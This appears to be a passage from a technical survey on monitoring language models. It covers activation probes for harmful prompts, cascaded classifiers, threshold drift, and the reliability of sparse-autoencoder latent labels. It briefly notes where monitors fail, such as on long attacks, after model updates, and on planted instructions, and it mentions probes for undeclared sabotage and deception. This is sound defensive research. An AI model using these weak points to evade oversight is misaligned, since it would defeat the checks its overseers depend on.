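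The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last row is for a language model prompted to classify each request.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary short | False positives, long | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 |
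| Attention probe, using maximum | 1.88 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 |

The mean linear probe caught most of the short attacks but missed 99.13% of the long ones. Replacing the attention weights in an attention probe with a maximum eliminated the misses on long attacks, but the probe then flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

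For further experiments, the researchers selected a probe that combines attention with rolling windows. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so tokens outside a window don't reduce the weight of a harmful token inside it. This probe missed 3.03% of the long attacks. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold.

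Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error, but this helped much less than changing the design. They also generated about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best. Both of the designs they studied further relied on a kind of maximum. In resampling tests, the selected probe beat the simpler designs more than 99% of the time but beat the better AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, so there is little reason to prefer either of these two.

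The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives. Even so, the findings informed the probes that Google put on user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Base rates and cascades

The selected probe's false positive rate of 0.7% is low, but harmful prompts are rare. Assume, purely for illustration, that there are 100 in every million. With the probe's error rates on short prompts, the results would be:

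- Of the 100 harmful prompts, the probe catches about 91 and misses about 9.
- Of the 999,900 harmless prompts, it wrongly flags about 7,000.

Only about one in 78 of the roughly 7,100 flags would be correct. A flag is strong evidence that a prompt is harmful, since it multiplies the odds by about 131 (the Bayes factor), but those odds start at about 1 to 10,000. If harmful prompts were ten times as common, about one flag in nine would be correct. At the original prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flags to be correct.

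These figures also depend on who uses the service. The 0.7% comes from coding prompts, and a service popular with security professionals would receive more of the questions the probe tends to flag by mistake.

Refusing 7,000 harmless requests to stop 91 harmful ones would be hard to justify, but having a language model check all 7,100 is affordable. A *cascade* is a system of this kind, in which a cheap classifier handles most of the traffic and passes some of it to an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds:

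$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } S \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } S \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The language model therefore reads only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 8% of the prompts, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for lower error.

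A second classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose Flash checked all 7,100 flags and its errors were independent of the probe's. At its measured rates for short prompts, it would keep the flags on about 84 of the 91 harmful prompts and about 21 of the 7,000 harmless ones, so four in five of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, prompts that confuse a probe are likely to be harder than average for a language model too, which would make the improvement smaller.

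In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending more traffic to the language model reduced the error only up to a point. After that the error rose again, presumably because the language model's wrong answers were replacing correct ones from the probe.

### The probe stage of Claude's safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for monitoring both requests to Claude and Claude's replies. The system must detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while Claude is still writing the reply. Its first stage is the linear probe behind Wu and Wei's CC++. The probe reads every layer and scores every token. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written to get past Claude's safeguards, probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

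Unlike a probe that reads only complete texts, such a probe has to make a prediction at every token, but its training label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Standard training would push the probe's prediction towards 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving tokens unequal weight in the training loss. They first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$, and then minimise

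$$\sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \bar z_t\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_{j}/\tau}}$$

where $y$ is the training label, $\ell$ is the same penalty as in logistic regression, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 1. A token with a smoothed score of 4 has about 3,000 times the weight of a token with a score of −4 in the same exchange. The probe can therefore give the harmless paragraph a low score at almost no cost, as long as its score rises when the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm. Both the smoothing and the weighting improved the results, and the combination worked best.

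A deployed probe uses an exponential moving average (EMA) instead of the sliding window because an EMA needs to store only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27B model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4B model.

The production system is a cascade with a single threshold. If the probe's score exceeds the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe's score is still included because its errors correlated less with the classifier's than another text classifier's errors did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data.

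Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a *shadow deployment*, meaning that the system scored traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier design in which a single large classifier read every exchange.

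The probe's main contribution is to reduce the computation needed. The earlier design flagged 0.038% of production traffic, slightly less than the new one. A low flag rate doesn't show that most flags are correct. If 100 in a million exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier illustration, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be wrong. Flag rates on live traffic also don't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Testers who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system found one high-risk vulnerability. Protecting any of these monitors from deliberate evasion remains an unsolved problem.

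### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues chose a broader concept than cyberattacks or weapons. Their probes detect whether a conversation is *high-stakes*, meaning that the model's replies could lead to significant harm, as when someone asks for medical advice. Such a monitor could direct closer scrutiny to the conversations where mistakes matter most. The researchers trained the probes on layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six existing datasets that include medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

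Combining tokens by attention, by the mean, or by a related rule that weights tokens by their own scores worked best, and using only the last token worked worst. The mean's good performance doesn't contradict the Gemini results, because these texts had at most about 4,000 tokens, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation rather than one short passage.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training examples, about the same as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes took about 16,000 operations per token, while prompting Llama-3.3-70B took about 140 billion. However, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The researchers conclude that neither should be used alone where a false positive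 directly affects a user.

The test data probably make the task look easier than it would be in deployment. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous. They also balanced each dataset so that half the examples were high-stakes.

The dataset's balance matters for their cascade, which sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, checking 40% of the conversations worked as well as checking all of them with the Llama model alone. In a balanced dataset, the median lies near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, nearly all the conversations around the median would be clearly harmless, and the cascade would waste its language-model checks on them. A deployed version would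 need a different rule for selecting conversations.

Adding just 32 examples from the deployment setting to the synthetic training data noticeably improved the probes, and with enough of these examples the probes' AUROC exceeded that of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Some of the remaining mistakes depended on single words. For example, a probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency".

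### Keeping a threshold valid

A monitor's threshold can stop working as intended even if its users and the concept stay the same. One possible cause is a change in how the hardware rounds numbers. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Rounding also depends on the number format, because 16-bit formats keep fewer digits than 32-bit ones. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and checked whether the probes' verdicts changed when only these settings did.

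The share of verdicts that changed was 0.076% for probes that read the end of the prompt and 2.8% for probes that read the twentieth token of the model's reply. Rounding barely affected the probes directly, but it changed what the models wrote. When two candidates for the next token have almost the same probability, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the reply. At the twentieth token, 0.15% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced the same tokens, compared with 12.9% where they had produced different ones.

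Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A company investigating a flag may therefore be unable to reproduce it by rerunning the same prompt, even if the monitor's overall performance is stable. The tasks were detecting spam and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Khatri expects safety probes to be affected more, since they run at low false positive rates on harder examples.

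Updating the model is a greater risk. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In that one comparison, the share of harmful prompts that the probe detected also fell, from 74% to 37%. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

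AUROC can't detect this kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more of the harmless prompts end up above the threshold. Eight of the ten large increases came from updates that turned a base model into an assistant, an unusual change to make to a model that is already being monitored. But one of the other two came from an update between two assistant versions of Llama, and the large fall came from an update between two assistant versions of Mistral.

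Shire and Kim's remedy is for the company to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again with the updated model and move the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the nine comparisons where they report this test, the adjustment brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. It needs no new training labels, but it assumes that the stored prompts resemble current traffic.

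How many harmless prompts does a threshold need? Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out the minimum. Suppose that someone sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless examples. The true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ examples happened to miss the top fraction $\alpha$ of harmless scores, which has a probability of at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, they need

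$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 59 examples for a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and nearly 6,000 for 0.05%. A threshold at the highest harmless score may miss many harmful examples, so a useful monitor will usually need more data. Messages from the same conversation also don't count as independent examples.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it checks a harmless task, and the checks are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1 - 0.95^n$. That is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. AI agents can easily need that many checks because they carry out tasks over many steps. Their users need to know the false positive rate for a whole task, which a test that scores each step separately doesn't measure.

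### Activations compared with the visible text

Everything in an activation comes from the model's weights and the text it has read, so in principle a reader with unlimited computing power could predict from the text anything that a probe can predict from the activation. Gao puts this in terms of information. If $O$ is the complete text that the model has read, $A = f(O)$ is the activation and $Y$ is the outcome that the monitor should predict, then

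$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

This means that once you know $O$, learning $A$ tells you nothing more about $Y$. But real classifiers have limited computing power, and the model may have done useful computation to produce $A$ that a small text classifier can't repeat. Whether activations help therefore depends on the particular text classifier and has to be tested.

Gao tested this in four settings, comparing a text-based monitor with a joint monitor that also used activations. The table gives AUROC and the percentage of positive cases each monitor detected at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

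| Prediction | AUROC, text | AUROC, joint | Detected, text | Detected, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38 | 64 |
| Model will refuse | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61 | 72 |
| Agent will follow instructions planted in its data | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent will fail at a web task | 0.850 | 0.871 | – | – |

In the first row, which uses data from McKenzie and colleagues' study, activations improved detection considerably, although the text-based monitor was a simple one that used only words. For refusals, the text-based monitor also used forecasts from a 14B language model, and activations still helped. Activations didn't help in the third setting, which also used such forecasts. The text-based monitor detected two of the 38 positive cases, and the joint monitor detected one. The fourth setting had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to set a threshold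 under Gao's rule.

The third setting also shows how misleading AUROC can be. Another activation monitor, which averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts at the task but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% threshold. When Gao set the threshold to allow 10% false alarms, the main activation monitor produced 18.7% on the test cases, probably because these differed from the cases used to set the threshold. Gao considers the data insufficient because the plan called for at least 40 positive cases. The test also covered only one agent and one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that activation monitors generally fail on agents.

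*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more favourable result for probes meant to detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. The probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost, and they didn't need the model's written reasoning. This is compatible with Gao's argument, because a monitor that sees only actions has less information than the model did. The paper strongly recommends probes for any deployment of potentially risky models, such as those with strong offensive cybersecurity capabilities, but acknowledges that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

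## Sparse autoencoders and the labelling of their units

Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody was looking for. A named unit is a good sign of its concept only if the autoencoder has learned a unit that fires when the concept is present and seldom otherwise, and the label describes that unit accurately.

### How an autoencoder makes its units

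The *encoder* turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and the *decoder* tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and $b$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent. A latent has two vectors of its own: a row of $W_e$, which determines when it fires, and a column of $W_d$, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

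$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part of the training loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to 0. Some designs replace the second penalty with a fixed rule, such as a *TopK* autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to 0. Typically fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's latents are active at once. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined an autoencoder that turns the 3,584 entries of an activation from Google's Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 latents.

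To see what the encoder gets right and wrong, suppose three concepts have directions of length 1 that lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. Each latent takes the dot product of the activation with its own direction and applies ReLU, with all the constants set to 0.

| Concepts present | Activation | Dot products | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) |
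| Concepts 1 and 2, each at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three, each at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

With one concept present, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, the right latents fire at half the correct strength because each concept's direction partly cancels the other's. With all three, the directions cancel completely, so no readout could recover any of the concepts.

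Different encoder weights wouldn't solve the problem. For latent 1 to be right when concept 1 appears alone, its encoder vector needs a dot product of 1 with the first direction and a constant of 0. To be right in both pairs, the vector also needs a dot product of 0 with each of the other two directions. These dot products sum to 1, but they must sum to zero because the three directions do. A method that searches for the best strengths separately for each activation can find (1, 1, 0).

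The same error appears at realistic sizes. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial activations with 768 entries from 3,072 known directions, about 60 of them active at a time. A ReLU autoencoder learned the directions almost perfectly, but its latents had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true strengths. Keeping the learned directions and searching for the best strengths for each activation raised the correlation to 0.975. So even when a latent has the right direction, its activation is only a rough guide to how strongly a concept is present.

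### Splitting, absorption and sharding

Researchers choose the number of latents, and that choice affects what each one responds to. Several latents in a larger autoencoder may cover what one latent covers in a smaller one, which is called *feature splitting*. The narrower latents are sometimes meaningful. Using their own method, Choi and colleagues found one unit for golden retrievers in a small dictionary for the image model CLIP. In a dictionary four times as large, they found six related units for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies.

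Other splits are arbitrary. In the Gemma autoencoder, an expert working with Kim and colleagues found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a separate latent. A label such as "references to 'state'" described that separate latent correctly, so checking latents one at a time wouldn't have revealed that the "sta" latent missed the word. Three experts attributed between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 latents to splits of this kind. These counts are probably too low, since each expert's results included at most 44% of the cases in a later reference set.

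*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) illustrates a related problem, *absorption*, with a general mathematics latent that stays off when a specific algebra latent fires. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose mathematics has direction $m$ and what is specific to algebra has direction $a$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that a text about algebra produces $m + a$. Two latents, each active at 1, can reconstruct this exactly with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single algebra latent with direction $(m + a)/\sqrt{2}$ can also reconstruct it exactly, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the single latent. Someone who looked only at what activates the general latent would see calculus and geometry, label the latent "mathematics", and then miss texts about algebra when using it to detect mathematics.

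Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use the term *sharding* for another pattern, in which two latents add nearly the same direction to the activation but fire in different contexts. In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity of their decoder directions was 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. In the same sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the score of the same next token, "aim", in most of the prompts. The two latents would get different labels because they fire in different contexts, although their directions affect the model similarly.

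Sharding also occurs in other pairs. Across many autoencoders, an average of 21.5% of the latent pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired. This second pattern is compatible with absorption but doesn't establish it, so neither figure is an absorption rate.

Splitting can also happen because a concept has several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations by adding points from circles, spheres and other low-dimensional shapes. A TopK autoencoder spread each shape over many latents, and the best-matching latent explained only about 53% of the variation in a shape's contribution. Autoencoders that treat a small group of directions as one unit explained 93% to 97%. The days of the week, which several language models represent in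 a circle, would plausibly be split in this way by ordinary latents.

### Missing concepts and differences between training runs

Some concepts may get no latent at all. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so nobody can count the missing ones directly, but experiments on artificial data give an indication. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the number of true directions strongly affected how well autoencoders recovered them. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its matched learned direction when all directions were equally common.

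| True directions | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The last TopK figure is close to failure, because the best match among 12,288 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.14. Recovery was also worse when some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings is closest to a real model, so we can't use these figures to estimate what share of concepts a particular autoencoder misses. But an autoencoder can look normal and still miss most of the directions in the data. The TopK autoencoder in the last row did so while keeping exactly 60 latents active, the true average.

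Two training runs on the same data can produce different latents, because training starts from random weights. Choi and colleagues trained autoencoders three times in each of 36 settings, covering two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. In a ReLU autoencoder with 12,288 latents trained on CLIP, one of the image models, only about 4,000 latents had close counterparts in the other runs (similarity above 0.7). A label for one of the other 8,000 or so may describe something that appeared in that run only by chance.

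To fix this, the researchers replace the encoder with a search for the best strengths for each activation. The search still uses a sparsity penalty, which makes the strengths too small. In the three-direction example, a penalty of 0.1 (with half the squared error as the reconstruction term) gives (0.8, 0.8, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0). A second fit, without the penalty and using only the units already selected, corrects this. The researchers also penalise similar directions that are active together, which prevents duplicates.

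This method matched nearly every true direction in all 16 artificial settings. On real activations from CLIP, it found about 9,000 consistent units. Across all 36 settings, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six kinds of autoencoder. The best of those autoencoders did almost as well as this method. The search takes more computation than a single encoder pass, and nobody has tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

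Two runs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a unit corresponds to something in the model. But on artificial data, methods with more consistent directions also recovered more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. When Choi and colleagues used one or five units to classify texts, their method did about as well as ordinary autoencoders, so consistency didn't make the units noticeably better detectors.

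### How a latent gets its label

An autoencoder with a million latents has far too many for people to read through, so most labels now come from language models. OpenAI researchers introduced the procedure in 2023 for neurons, and it works the same way for latents:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and save passages that activate the latent, marking the tokens where it fires.
2. Give some of these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
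3. Test whether the description predicts where the latent fires on passages that the language model hasn't seen.

If a latent's label is based only on the passages that activate it most strongly, it may not fit those that activate it more weakly. Kim and colleagues divided each latent's activating passages into four groups by activation strength and took five from each. They then obtained labels from three language models, reasoning that a description is more likely to be right if several models agree on it. But the models may share biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

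There are several ways to carry out the last step.

- In *detection*, a language model reads the label and a mixture of passages and predicts which ones activate the latent.
- In *fuzzing*, the passages all activate the latent, but only some have the right tokens marked. The language model has to tell correct marking from random marking.
- In *embedding* scoring, a text encoder turns the label and the passages into vectors. The score is the AUROC for separating activating passages from others by their similarity to the label.
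- In *generation*, a language model writes new passages from the label alone, and the researchers check whether these activate the latent.

Disagreement between these tests can be informative. A label that scores well on detection but badly on fuzzing probably captures the topic of the passages but not the particular words that trigger the latent. Embedding scores depend on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) examined a related score that measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. The score was consistently higher with CLIP as the encoder than with DINOv3, another image model, because CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors.

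Zhang and Wang point out further flaws in how researchers score labels. For example, a latent might fire on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, 0.01% of tokens in total. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, and a label that mentions only Socrates would then get a perfect score because it correctly implies that the latent won't fire on the sample. Adding activating passages to the test, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Another method divides activation strengths into ten bins of equal width up to the maximum. If the maximum is 100 and nearly all other activations are below 10, almost every passage falls in the lowest bin and the test can't distinguish them.

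Zhang and Wang instead give a language model a latent's label and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to order the passages by activation. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. They tested the method on 80 artificial latents, each with a correct label and a wrong one that swapped high and medium activation. Their method scored the correct label higher for all 80 latents, the ten-bin method did so for 67, and methods that only test whether a latent fires did so for at most 22.

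### A reliable unit that misses most of its concept

A label can score well even if its latent is a poor detector of the concept the label names. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts contain a concept. A latent fires on 44 texts, 40 of which contain the concept, and misses the other 60 that do.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Latent silent | 60 | 896 | 956 |
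| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

When the latent fires, the concept is present 91% of the time, so anyone who reads the activating texts will name the latent after the concept. But the latent doesn't fire on 60 of the 100 texts that contain the concept. When it doesn't fire, the probability that the concept is present falls only from 10% to 6.3%, so a silent latent is almost no evidence that the concept is absent.

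Detection scoring wouldn't reveal the problem, because silent texts that contain the concept are too rare in a random sample to affect the score much. Suppose the test uses the 44 activating texts and 44 random silent ones, and the scorer recognises the concept perfectly. It will classify 40 of the activating texts correctly. Only about three of the silent texts will contain the concept, so it will also classify about 41 of those correctly, for an accuracy of 92%.

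Tian and colleagues designed a test for this kind of failure. They defined a latent's *sensitivity* as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 activating passages, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. They didn't give the model a label, so a bad label can't explain a low score. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because such labels were sometimes too general.

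The main test used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents and removed those that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing on shortened versions of the passages, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with excellent label scores (at least 0.9), 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

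Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini might explain the failures, so people judged 62 generated passages that hadn't activated their latents, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than to poor imitation.

Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, but their count of 82 out of 1,347 is about 6%. The true share may be higher, since the filters removed nearly four-fifths of the latents and favoured common, simple ones. The test is also lenient because it uses only close imitations of known activating passages, so a mathematics latent that never fires on algebra could still get a perfect score. A latent needs this kind of sensitivity to be a good detector of its labelled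 concept, but sensitivity alone isn't sufficient.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. The decline appeared in all seven designs tested, including one meant to avoid the problems of large autoencoders. This fits with splitting and absorption, since adding latents gives each one more neighbours that could fire in its place. Enlarging an autoencoder to cover more concepts may therefore make it a less reliable detector of the concepts it already covered.

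### Training a model to write better labels

If a label is accurate, texts written from it should activate the latent. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this as a training signal in *SAEExplainer*. They insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model's activations and prompt the model to describe what the direction represents. They first train the model on existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The model then generates several candidate labels for each new latent, and another model writes texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the positive example in a training pair, and a plausible candidate with lower activation becomes the negative one. Two rounds of training on these pairs make the model more likely to generate labels like the positive examples.

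For example, Neuronpedia's label for one Gemma latent described web development and programming instructions in general, and a text written from that label didn't activate the latent at all. The trained model's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, higher than the maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records.

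In the second example, GPT-5 had labelled a Llama latent as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". The text for that label again produced an activation of 0. The trained model's label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and the text for it produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a previous maximum of 3.0. This shows that GPT-5's label was too broad, but it doesn't show that film titles matter, because all three uses of "Hates" in the text were in film titles. A fairer test would also use the word outside a film title.

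The table gives *generative accuracy* in per cent, which measures how often texts written from a label activate the latent. He and colleagues tested two layers of each model, using latents that weren't in the training data.

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
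| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The default labels, which the older model GPT-4o mini wrote, did badly. Anyone who searches a public catalogue for a concept and trusts its labels is relying on descriptions of this quality. Much of the improvement came simply from using a stronger model to write the labels. SAEExplainer did better still, but its training reward is very similar to this test, which gives it an advantage. A more independent test measures how well a label describes the latent's effect on the model's output. He and colleagues beat the best alternative on that test in five of the six cases, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

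The reward uses only the strongest activation among the texts, so a label that describes one powerful trigger can score higher than an accurate description of everything the latent responds to. The method should reduce labels that are too broad, but it could produce labels that are too narrow. Generative accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, because it isn't measured on texts that the label leaves out.

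### How many latents have good labels?

To make their estimate, Kim and colleagues built a visual tool that sorts failures by cause. Three experts each spent about two hours using it on the 16,384 Gemma latents. They placed a latent in one of five categories: an arbitrary split, a good label, a label that missed a surface pattern such as a prefix, a label that missed the context, or *noisy activation*, where the passages had no coherent pattern to describe. Each expert assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand, some of which were intermediate decisions, and a classifier extended these judgments to the remaining latents.

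Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the latents had good labels and 43% to 46% had noisy activation. If the experts are right, better labelling can't fix most of the failures, because nearly half the latents have nothing clear to label.

These percentages are rough because they depend heavily on the classifier. The researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents that one author had labelled with help from a language model. On macro-F1, an average score across the five categories where 1 is perfect, the experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set isn't ground truth, because it contains an unusually large share of difficult cases and reflects one author's reading of the categories.

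The gap between automatic scoring and the experts is still worrying. When Kim and colleagues sorted the latents using only similarity and label scores, they identified 10% of the noisy latents in the reference set and classified 58% of those latents as having good labels. The experts identified 67% to 87%. It seems that a language model can write a plausible description of an incoherent set of passages that predicts activations well enough to pass the automatic scoring.

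The latents with the largest share of activation seem to be no better than the rest. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's average share of the total activation in more than 600 autoencoders. On their ordering test, labels for the top quarter of latents gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was five to six points in autoencoders with TopK-type rules and was not significant in two other designs. The top quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average.

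The paper describes these latents as contributing most to the model's computation, but a latent's share of activation doesn't measure its effect on the model's output. The result is more relevant to people who look at the most active latents to see what a model is doing. On this evidence, those latents are no easier to describe than the others, and often slightly harder.

### Are individual neurons more legible than they seem?

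The weaknesses of autoencoders strengthen the case for reading neurons directly. As Tian and colleagues point out, neurons are part of the model, while latents are learned approximations. Two researchers who study the same model will find the same neurons, with no training runs to compare and no reconstruction error. If a neuron's label fails, the label must be wrong, but a latent's label can also fail because the latent was learned badly.

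Some neurons are also easy to describe. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues documented neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each preferring a particular orientation. The usual scoring methods may also undervalue neurons, because they look for a single concept per unit. In the two-neuron code described earlier, neuron 1 was the sum of concepts A and B, and neuron 2 was their difference. Both have short, exact descriptions, but a labeller looking for one concept in each would call them incoherent.

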